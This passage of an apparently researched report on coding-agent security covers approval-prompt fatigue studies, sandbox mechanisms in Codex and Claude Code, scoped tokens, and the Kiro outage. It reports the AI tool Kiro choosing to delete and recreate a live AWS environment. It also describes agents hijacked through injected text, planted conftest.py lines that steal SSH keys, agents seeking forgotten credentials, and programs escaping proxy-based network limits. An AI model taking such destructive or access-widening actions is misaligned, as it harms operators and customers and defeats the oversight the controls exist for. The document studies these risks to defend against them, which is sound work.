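An experiment that Anthropic described in August is better evidence, because the researchers knew which prompt was dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

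The testers worked in a test environment, where a careless click couldn't delete their own files, so developers on their own laptops may do better. The decline over the session may also be partly due to which testers were left, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts. But even if real developers catch three times as many bad commands as the testers did, they miss more than half. At the testers' average rate, the developer in the hypothetical day would spend 20 minutes on prompts and stop one bad command about every four days.

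### Approving without a close look

Survey results suggest that developers know they approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they did this "often" or "very often" for at least one of seven types of action. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

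Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

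Participants reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be sensible. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allowlists, which matter because a developer whose list already approves routine commands sees prompts mostly for unusual ones, and skimming those is riskier.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

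In the same survey, though, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Approval prompts may therefore still work for a few obviously serious actions, provided the harness doesn't mix them in with dozens of other prompts.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. This is a problem for any harness that offers to save a rule after the user has approved similar commands several times, because a rule saved by a tired developer stays until somebody deletes it.

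### Wider rules and no rules

Other users reduce the number of prompts by changing the settings. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program such as Python to run any script, which is practically the same thing. (It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of the ones who wrote rules.)

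Some users turn the prompts off altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips them. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but the second step is fairly ordinary and much less drastic. Users disabled office allowlists too. Sedgewick and colleagues describe this as a typical problem and note that many products run hidden so that users won't discover them.

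Anthropic's data show what users did but not why. Some may skip prompts because they work in a container, where that is reasonable. Others may supervise differently. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction over several minutes, but it is much less useful against a single command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

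### Do fewer prompts help?

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, as we would expect if they stop reading because there are too many.

Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve or reject every action. Another group first set a standing rule, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. (A third group had a model review the actions.)

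The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them. People with standing rules also blocked fewer of the excessive actions, about 40% compared with about 60% for people who judged every action separately.

Rules alone let through few of the excessive actions in this group. People approved 133 of the 148 that went through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still went to a prompt. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't explain why people with fewer prompts approved more. The experiment also used everyday tasks with no real consequences, and developers may behave differently when the agent is working on their own code.

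A sandbox can also make many prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, the 40 prompts in the invented day would fall to six or seven, slightly fewer than with the 98% allowlist, and the developer wouldn't have to write the extra rules.

Anthropic didn't publish the underlying counts, and its employees' projects may suit a sandbox better than other people's. The figure also doesn't show whether the employees read the remaining prompts more carefully. A sandbox also needs upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or host system breaks the isolation.

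## Giving the agent narrower permissions than the user

Setting up a sandbox takes work, but it can stop commands that nobody thought to put on a blocklist. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025), written for programmers adding a sandbox to their own software, uses Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans's definition of sandboxing, in which a program can choose to restrict a process's privileges from its own code, without administrator authority over the machine.

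Ordinary file permissions can't give the agent narrower access than the developer, because they apply to the whole account. The developer could remove `dev`'s permission to read the SSH key, but then `git push` from the developer's own terminal would fail too. The agent could also undo the change, since `dev` owns the key and any process running as `dev` can restore the permission.

With a sandbox, the harness instead restricts the process just before the command starts, and neither that process nor any process it starts can remove the restriction. If the sandbox makes `~/payroll` read-only, the kernel stops every command from deleting files there, including commands installed later, whereas a denylist would have to name dozens of commands.

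### What each mechanism restricts

Every operating system has its own mechanisms for limiting permissions, and a harness usually hides them behind one policy. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex translates a single setting into different restrictions on macOS, Linux and Windows.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, network connections and other operations, according to a profile that the harness writes | Exists only on macOS |
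| Landlock (Linux) | Which folders a process can read or change, which TCP ports it can use, and which processes it can signal | Can't distinguish one internet host from another |
| seccomp (Linux) | Which kinds of request a process can make to the kernel | Can't distinguish one file from another |
| bubblewrap (Linux) | Which files and network connections a process can see | Needs a kernel feature that some versions of Linux restrict |
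| A separate user account | Everything that ordinary file permissions cover, plus the network if a firewall rule names the account | An administrator has to create it |
| A container | Files, processes and network, all at once | Shares the host's kernel |
| A virtual machine | The same, with a kernel of its own | Needs its own copy of the developer's tools |

The three Linux tools work differently. With Landlock, the harness gives the kernel a list of permitted folders before pytest starts, and if pytest tries to open the SSH key, the kernel refuses. Bubblewrap gives the command a private view of the filesystem, in which most folders might be read-only and `~/shop` writable. It can leave out `~/.ssh` altogether, so pytest finds no such folder. Seccomp filters a program's requests to the kernel. When a program asks to open a file, the filter receives the memory address of the file's name but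 can't read the name itself.

Harnesses therefore combine sandboxing mechanisms. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access. Codex now uses bubblewrap with seccomp by default.

### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

On Windows, OpenAI had to build the Codex sandbox from parts Microsoft designed for other purposes. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or give Codex full access.

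The team considered three existing features. AppContainer puts an app inside a boundary enforced by the operating system, but it suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance. Codex starts shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else the agent picks, so nobody could list its needs beforehand.

Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, isolates programs more strongly and runs far more software than AppContainer. But Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the user's own tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox.

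Mandatory Integrity Control gives processes and files a trust level. A process can't write to a file with a higher level than its own, even if the file's ordinary permissions allow it. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and marked the project folder as low too. But then every other process running at that level on the computer could have written to the project.

Instead, the team built a prototype around security identifiers (SIDs), which Windows uses to identify users and groups in its permission lists. A program can create a SID that belongs to no real user. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folder the user had added, but denied it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project.

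Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token is Windows's record of a process's identity and rights. When a process has a write-restricted token, Windows checks every write against both the user's own identity and a separate list of SIDs. Codex's list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the built-in group Everyone.

If the developer kept the same two projects on a Windows laptop, the checks would work out like this:

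| What the command tries to change | Does the user have permission? | Does a SID on the list have permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_invoice.py` in the shop project | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| `salaries.csv` in the payroll project | Yes | No | Blocked |
| The shop's `.git` folder | Yes | No, Codex has denied it | Blocked |
| A system file | No | No | Blocked |
| A folder that anyone on the computer may write to | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

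The last row shows a gap, but only for folders that were already open to everyone. The second check doesn't apply to reading, so commands could still read anything the user could.

The prototype's network restriction was much weaker. OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights, which ruled out Windows Firewall. Codex instead set environment variables that direct programs to send their traffic through a proxy (a program that relays connections) at a dead address. Another variable made Git's SSH connections fail immediately. Codex also put dummy `ssh` and `scp` scripts in a folder that Windows searches before the folders containing the real programs.

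This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables, start the real `ssh` by its full path, or open a connection directly. Hostile code would do that on purpose, and Wiesen points out that plenty of well-meant programs would do it too because they contain their own networking code. Like a command rule, the restriction worked only on programs that behaved as expected.

A firewall rule would apply however a program opened its connection, but Windows Firewall had no way to pick out the agent's commands:

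- A rule for the user's account would also cut off the developer's own programs.
- A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the Git and Python processes that Codex starts.
- A rule for `python.exe` would block every Python script on the computer.
- A rule for `sandbox-write` was impossible, because the firewall doesn't look at the extra list in a restricted token.

So OpenAI dropped its goal of working without administrator rights. During set-up, Codex now creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing connections from the first. The agent's commands run under one of these accounts and still carry a write-restricted token. A program running under the offline account can no longer reach the network by ignoring the proxy variables, because the firewall blocks the account itself.

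The new accounts created another problem, because by default a Windows user can't read another user's profile folder, where people keep most of their files. OpenAI wanted the agent's commands to be able to read whatever the developer could, so the set-up program grants the new accounts access to the developer's profile, the Windows folder and the folders for installed programs. Changing permissions on that many files can be slow, so Codex does it in the background. Its list of folders is a best effort and may not cover everything the developer can read.

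A separate account would have kept most of the developer's private files from the agent without extra configuration, but OpenAI removed that protection so existing tools would keep working. That may well have been the right choice for a product that has to work on strangers' computers, but a developer who knows which files a project needs can be stricter.

The final design has other drawbacks. Codex has to store passwords for the two accounts, which it encrypts and keeps where the accounts can't read them. It also needs an extra program to start each command, because `codex.exe`, running as the developer, couldn't reliably launch a process with another account's restricted token.

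Microsoft has since released a more direct option, Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on 7 October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). A developer declares which files, network connections, processes and parts of the user interface a program may use, and MXC enforces those limits while the program runs. Codex's development notes for September, collected by Navigara, already include MXC as a setting for the Windows sandbox.

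### What Codex and Claude Code restrict by default

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agenten-Sandbox* that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026. Their defaults differ. In the table below, the Codex entries come from Wiesen and the mid-2026 versions of two OpenAI guides, *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox*. The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's current documentation. WSL2 is a Microsoft feature that runs Linux inside Windows.

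| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No; the user turns it on with `/sandbox` |
| Reads | Files almost anywhere | Most of the machine, including `~/.ssh` |
| Writes | The project and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, except certain settings and start-up files |
| Network | Off | Only through a proxy, whose list of allowed hosts starts empty |
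| Platforms | macOS, Linux, WSL2 and Windows | macOS, Linux and WSL2 |

The first row matters most, because the rest of the Claude Code column applies only to people who have turned the sandbox on. Even then, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a required program such as bubblewrap is missing. Anyone who relies on the sandbox should set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit instead. When bubblewrap is missing, Codex warns at startup and tries its own helper program.

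Commands run by Claude Code can still reach hosts when its list of allowed hosts is empty. When a command tries to reach an unlisted host, Claude Code normally asks someone whether to allow the connection. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows the connection unless the user or an administrator has locked the list.

Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, so a sandboxed command can't delete the shop's version history, but it can't save a commit either. Claude Code leaves most of `.git` writable but protects its `config` file and its `hooks` folder, which holds scripts that Git runs automatically. If a sandboxed command could add a script there, the script would run with the developer's full permissions the next time the developer used Git in an ordinary terminal. Claude Code also protects `.bashrc` in the project folder and other files that shells run when they start.

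By default, both products let commands read the SSH key, but the network limit stops them from sending it away. That protection weakens with every host the developer allows. *Sandboxing Coding Agents* (Holloran, 2026) gives the example of a developer who allows `github.com`, which means a hijacked agent that can read a secret could publish it on GitHub without escaping the sandbox. Holloran recommends allowing a package registry rather than all of GitHub, and keeping secrets out of the sandbox.

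### A policy for the invoice test

Codex lets users write their own permission profiles, a feature still in beta in mid-2026. This one would suit the job of fixing the invoice test:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":slash_tmp" = "write"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

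[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = false
```

The first line selects the profile, and `:workspace_roots` stands for the folder where the developer started Codex, here `~/shop`. The other lines have these effects:

| Line | Effect on the laptop |
|---|---|
| `":minimal" = "read"` | Commands can read the system files that common tools need. No line mentions the rest of the home folder, so they can't read `~/payroll`, the SSH key or a cloud token stored there |
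| `":slash_tmp" = "write"` | Pytest can create its temporary files in `/tmp` |
| `"." = "write"` | The agent can correct the invoice code, and can also delete it |
| `".git" = "read"` | The agent can look at earlier versions but can't change or delete them |
| `".codex" = "read"` | The agent can't edit the project's Codex settings, which might give it more access next time |
| `"**/*.env" = "deny"` | Commands can't read files of passwords inside the project |
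| `enabled = false` | Commands can't connect to the internet |

With this profile, the planted lines in `conftest.py` fail at the first step, because pytest can't read the key. The faulty helper that would have deleted `~/payroll` fails too. The agent can still delete `tests/test_invoice.py`.

The rule about `.env` files is easy to forget because the project folder as a whole has to be readable. In Codex, a ban on a specific path holds even inside a folder that commands may write to. Arrange Act Assert warns that in Claude Code, a developer who blocks the home folder and then allows access to the project also allows access to the project's `.env` file, unless a separate line blocks it.

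The profile may be too strict. The shop's tests will fail if they read their settings from `.env`, or if the developer installed pytest in the home folder outside `~/shop`. The developer can fix the pytest problem by adding a line that makes its folder readable. OpenAI recommends starting from one of its built-in profiles, which already include protections such as the one for `.codex`. But somebody who starts from the general-purpose editing profile and wants to hide the home folder still has to write that restriction.

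The profile also doesn't cover everything in the laptop's original list of dangers. File rules can't hide the cloud token if it is in an environment variable, and commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit Claude Code's environment variables by default, including any secrets. The profile also doesn't address stopping other programs that run as `dev`, which is a separate kind of permission. Landlock, for instance, can prevent a process from sending signals to anything outside its sandbox.

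When a task needs a credential, Claude Code can mask it with a placeholder instead of hiding it, much as Docker Sandboxes does. Its proxy then adds the real token only to requests for hosts the user has named. According to Anthropic, this requires the proxy to decrypt web traffic. On macOS, masking a credential file blocks access to it, so tools that need the file stop working. Masking protects only against theft, so a command can still delete storage at a named host if the token allows it.

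### Setting it up and finding out what breaks

Setting up a bubblewrap sandbox on Linux can mean weakening another protection. Bubblewrap needs to create user namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own private set of user IDs, and Ubuntu has blocked ordinary programs from doing this by default since version 24.04. Anthropic tells users to add an exception that covers only bubblewrap, while OpenAI's guide gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program. Anthropic's method is safer, though it takes longer to type, and both need an administrator's password. Bubblewrap may not work inside a container, because the container can block the same kernel feature.

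Some tools fail inside the sandbox. Claude Code directs commands to its proxy with the same kind of environment variables as OpenAI's Windows prototype, but a sandboxed command has no other way to reach the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network space with no outside connection, so a program that ignores the variables fails to connect instead of bypassing the restriction. This is much safer, but plain `ssh` and most database programs ignore the variables, so they can't connect even to a host the developer has allowed. The invoice test may fail for this reason if it needs a database.

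If the tool only needs one more folder to work, the developer can make that folder writable and keep the command in the sandbox. Claude Code can also exclude a command from the sandbox, which gives the command the developer's full access. Anthropic warns about excluding a command like `docker compose`, which reads its instructions from a file in the project, because the agent can edit that file and then run the command outside the sandbox.

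Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after asking, unless the user turns this off. If a tool often breaks in the sandbox, a developer can get used to approving commands that the sandbox would have restricted.

Codex's network settings are also easy to misconfigure. In the older settings format, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted internet access. To limit them to certain hosts, the developer also has to turn on a separate proxy. If the developer lists the permitted hosts but forgets to enable the proxy, commands can still reach any host.

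MCP servers run outside Claude Code's sandbox, so they may need their own. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of restricting an MCP server with the `codex sandbox` command.

### Sandlock and limits that change during a run

A fixed policy is awkward when a job needs different permissions at different times. For example, an agent needs internet access to install a missing library but not to run the tests afterwards. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can tighten its limits while a command is running. The sandbox needs neither administrator rights nor a container.

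Before a command starts, Sandlock limits which folders and ports it may use by writing Landlock and seccomp rules, which the kernel enforces by itself. Other details, such as which host a program tries to contact, are known only during the run. For these, the kernel pauses the program and passes the request to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox, which allows the request, refuses it or carries it out on the program's behalf. Sandlock refuses any request that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can safely decide.

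Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to avoid the race conditions that affected Janus. When a program tries to connect to an address, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the program can't substitute another address after the check. Sandlock relies on Landlock to check file path rules inside the kernel.

The harness can remove network access after an installation by giving Sandlock a function to call whenever a new program starts. When pytest starts, the function can cut off the network for the rest of the run. But it identifies pytest by name, and hostile code can rename a program. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this, and treat the name as a signal for tightening the limits, not as a security boundary. If the function never detects the name, the network stays on, though the limits set at the start still apply.

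Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions, each passing its output to the next. One stage could read private files without network access, while another could use the network but not open those files. This limits what a hijacked stage can do, but it doesn't clean the data passed between stages, so text from one can still mislead the next.

Sandlock adds little overhead. On the researchers' computer, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and starting one in a new Docker container took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. A Redis database handled about 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within normal variation. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of its normal speed. Sandlock slows network messages more when they have to go through the supervisor. A round trip on the same machine took 55 microseconds instead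 of 20, but that is still tiny compared with the time it takes to contact a server on the internet.

Unsloth, which makes software for training and running language models, lists longer delays for each tool call in its own product. In the invented working day of 400 commands, the total delay would be:

| Sandbox | Delay per command | Delay per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 5 ms | 2 seconds |
| bubblewrap (Linux) | 50 ms | 20 seconds |
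| Seatbelt (macOS) | 110 ms | 44 seconds |
| MXC (Windows) | 164 ms | 66 seconds |
| A new Docker container each time | About 260 ms | Under 2 minutes |

These figures come from different computers and programs, so we can't use them to rank the mechanisms. But even the slowest mechanism adds less time in a day than the hypothetical developer spent on four or five approval prompts, so speed is a poor reason to go without a sandbox. It's also a weak reason to avoid containers, because a developer can start one in the morning and use it all day.

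Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its limits. They tested reads and writes inside and outside the permitted folders, connections to allowed and forbidden hosts, access to private data from two stages, and limits on processes and memory. All ten results matched the policy, which shows that the rules work in simple cases. The researchers didn't test Sandlock against somebody trying to break out.

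Compatibility also looks promising but has had little testing. Python, Make, Node and pytest ran without modification once they had access to their temporary folders, and Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study of other tools for later. Sandlock also won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12, where it couldn't enforce all of its rules.

### Restricting a process or using a separate machine

Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines, or microVMs, over Sandlock for running hostile code from many customers on one computer. This is because a sandboxed process or a container shares a kernel with the developer's other programs, so a flaw in that kernel may let hostile code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and code that compromises that kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine.

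Holloran suggests a rule of thumb: use an ordinary sandbox or a locked-down container while the developer is watching the agent, and a microVM otherwise. But watching does little against a kernel exploit, which can finish before the developer has read the command. The choice should depend more on whose code the agent will run than on whether anyone is watching. An agent fixing a rounding error in a familiar project probably doesn't need a microVM, even if it runs overnight. The case for one is much stronger when the agent tests contributions from strangers, even with somebody at the keyboard.

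The developer also has to decide whether to run the agent itself inside the container. Doing so applies the container's limits to all the agent's tools. But as with Pi in plain Docker, the agent's commands may then be able to read its login for the model provider, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal that login if Codex has full access inside the container. The container also can't block the network completely, because the agent has to contact the model.

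*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement, which the software company Prime Radiant released as three prototypes in November. Claude Code, Codex or Pi runs on the developer's Mac as usual, but a server on the same computer runs its commands in a Linux virtual machine. The virtual machine contains only the folders the developer has chosen to share, as read-only or writable. It has no network access unless the developer turns on a proxy and lists the permitted hosts. The proxy can add API keys to outgoing requests, so the commands never have access to them.

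Willison argues for keeping the agent outside the sandbox because an agent inside could modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because the boundary is easier to inspect when only commands cross it. He also argues that a sandbox doesn't depend on a model's judgment, which matters for people who use cheaper or smaller models that make more mistakes and follow injected instructions more often.

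This works only if every tool uses the virtual machine. Willison's instructions for Pi include an option that replaces Pi's built-in tools with versions that send their work to the virtual machine. If the developer left the built-in file tool on, the agent could still use it to read the SSH key on the Mac.

OpenAI rejected a virtual machine on Windows because Codex has to use the developer's actual project, tools and environment. Sharing a folder with the virtual machine lets the agent edit the real project files, but the machine still needs its own Python, libraries and perhaps database. Installing these for the web shop might take an hour, after which the tests would run much as they do on a server. A developer who builds Mac apps couldn't do most of that work in a Linux virtual machine.

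The separate machine can also belong to the company that makes the agent. In Codex's cloud version, a set-up phase installs what the project needs, with access to the network and to any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the real GitHub token. Anthropic says the proxy checks details such as whether the agent is pushing to the right branch before it adds the token. In both cases, the agent can't reach the developer's laptop, but the company's servers hold a copy of the code.

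Files that an agent writes on a separate machine can still be unsafe. Once the agent has finished, the developer will probably run `pytest` in an ordinary terminal, and anything the agent wrote into `conftest.py` will run with the developer's full permissions. What sandboxed commands leave behind can also affect the harness. Codex's development notes for October, collected by Navigara, describe a fix for a flaw that let sandboxed commands redirect a file that Codex wrote after the commands had finished.

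## What operating-system permissions cannot express

Once the agent has fixed the invoice test, the developer may ask it to publish the fix. Git then needs the SSH key and a connection to the company's code server, so a sandbox that withholds either one blocks the job. If the developer allows both, the sandbox no longer distinguishes a push to a test branch from a push to the branch that the company deploys to its customers. (A branch is a separate line of versions of the same code.)

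The operating system's checks don't account for an action's purpose or its effects on another computer.

### Three pairs of commands

Each row below pairs a fairly harmless command with one that can do serious damage. Terraform sets up servers and other infrastructure from written descriptions, and `psql` sends commands to a PostgreSQL database.

| Usually harmless | Potentially serious | What both need on the laptop |
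|---|---|---|
| `git push origin invoice-fix` adds the fix to a test branch | `git push origin release` adds it to the branch that customers get | Run Git, read the SSH key, connect to the code server |
| `terraform plan` previews a change to the company's servers | `terraform apply` makes the change | Run Terraform, read the cloud token, connect to the cloud provider |
| `psql -c "SELECT * FROM invoices"` reads the invoices | `psql -c "DELETE FROM invoices"` deletes them all | Run `psql`, read the password, connect to the database server |

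(The Terraform row assumes that the team keeps Terraform's records online, as teams usually do.)

The kernel receives the word `plan` or `apply` when it starts the program, but its permission checks don't depend on it. The program then usually encrypts its request before passing it to the kernel to send, so inspecting the traffic at that point wouldn't help either.

SQLite stores a whole database in one ordinary file, so a sandbox can let an agent read a local database of invoices and stop it from deleting them. But if the agent has to correct one invoice, the file must be writable, and then the agent can delete every row.

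Security staff run into the same limit when they investigate what an agent did. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that traditional security logs record that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a connection, but not why. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results of tool calls. When an alert comes in, another AI agent uses these logs to help OpenAI's security team tell expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real trouble. The logs can help explain a deletion only after it has happened.

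Christodorescu and colleagues connect the difficulty to what security researchers call the semantic gap, where a control acts at a level that doesn't show what an action means. In their example, a rule about mouse clicks is nearly useless for an agent that operates a web browser, because a click can open a page or submit a payment.

### Where remote access gets decided

The laptop's kernel can prevent a push by blocking the connection. If it allows the connection, the code server accepts or rejects the push based on which account the SSH key belongs to and what that account may do, not on the laptop's file permissions.

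If the agent needs a sample invoice from the company's online storage, the developer might let its sandboxed commands read a cloud token and contact the storage provider. The agent could then delete that storage even if every file on the laptop were read-only.

Many tokens also work for anyone who has a copy. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that ordinary API keys, which programs use to access a service, don't prove the identity of the person or program using them. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that an attacker who takes over the OpenClaw assistant gains access to every credential it uses for the user.

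Remote services can often enforce distinctions that the laptop's operating system can't. A code server can refuse pushes to `release` from most accounts while accepting them on other branches. A cloud provider can issue read-only credentials, which are usually enough for a Terraform preview. PostgreSQL can let an account read a table but not delete rows from it.

Even database permissions can't express the purpose of an action. If the agent's job is to remove test orders from a table that also holds real ones, its database account needs permission to delete rows. The database can restrict which rows the account may delete, but only if something in the data marks the test orders. Otherwise, an account that can delete the test orders can also delete the real ones.

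### Narrow tokens and an identity for the agent

Developers commonly let agents use their accounts on remote services. NIST calls this credential sharing and says it destroys accountability, because the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. Running a local agent under the user's account has the same problem and also gives the agent broad access. NIST instead wants each agent to have its own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates the agent.

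OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access, already provides much of what this requires. For the web shop, it could work like this:

1. The harness asks the company's authorization server for a token and proves which agent is asking and for whom.
2. The server checks what the developer may delegate and what the company allows this agent to do.
3. It issues a token that lets the agent push to test branches of the shop's repository for the next 15 minutes.
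4. The code server checks the token on each push and refuses a push to `release`.

The code server can then record whether the agent or the developer took an action, and the company can revoke the agent's access without locking the developer out. The two are separate principals on the remote service, even if they still share an account on the laptop.

The token's short lifetime and narrow permission protect against different risks. If injected text leads the agent to send the token to an attacker, the attacker has at most 15 minutes to use it. But the agent can delete a database in one second, so an expiry time offers almost no protection against its own mistakes. To prevent those, the token has to leave out the dangerous permission.

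NIST also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request more specific permissions than the broad categories in traditional tokens.

Giving an agent a narrow token achieves little if it can also reach a broader one. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An agent may also ask its user for a password during a task, and the user may type it in. So the developer in our example would have to put the old cloud token out of the agent's reach as well as issue a new one. OpenAI stores login credentials for Codex and its connected tools in the operating system's keyring rather than in plain files. This is worth doing, but on Linux any program running as the user can often read credentials from an unlocked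 keyring.

OpenAI lists agent identity among its protections for agents that keep running between tasks, along with Codex's sandbox, automatic review, monitoring and trusted services that manage the agents. An agent with its own identity can still have broad access. According to *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), OpenAI runs such agents "with full access to codebases and plugins". An OpenAI employee describes one, Androidclaw, that traces a fault to its cause, writes a fix and merges it into the company's code. That job requires permission to change important code, so much of the agent's access may be necessary. Having its own identity makes it easier to see what the agent did and to change its permissions, but someone still has to decide what those permissions should be.

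How to choose a token's permissions is an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable", and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026). The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments that month. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI".) Companies can use the existing token standards now, but NIST has not yet published guidance on what a coding agent's token should allow.

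### Kiro and the deleted environment

Broad remote access can let a coding agent cause an outage. For example, Reuters reported on 20 February 2026, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon's own AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused an outage at the company's cloud business, AWS, the previous December.

According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use. They said Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was then interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder also reports that Amazon had written an internal review of the outage. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that the outage affected parts of mainland China.

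According to The Verge, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes. But it had its operator's permissions, and a human error had given that operator more access than expected.

Amazon confirms the interruption but rejects the newspaper's explanation. It attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use on AWS, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

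One remaining dispute is whether to blame the AI. The explanations are compatible as far as the mechanism goes, since the role made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the misconfigured role doesn't show whether an engineer working by hand would have deleted a live environment to make a change.

Amazon and some of its employees also disagree about how often this has happened. Several employees told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. A related dispute followed in March over a wider series of incidents at the company. Fortune reported that internal documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted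 changes" as a factor, and that somebody removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

Amazon's statement doesn't say what the engineers asked Kiro to do, which command or API request deleted the environment, or whether anyone approved that step. This limits what we can say about which control would have stopped it:

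| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A sandbox that limits files on the engineer's computer | No, unless it also withheld the AWS credentials |
| A list of permitted network hosts | Probably not, because Kiro needed to contact AWS to do its job |
| A role without permission to delete that environment | Yes, however Kiro made the request |
| Approval by a second person | Yes, if it covered this change and the second person noticed the deletion |
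| A command rule against deletion | Only if Kiro used a command that the rule matched |

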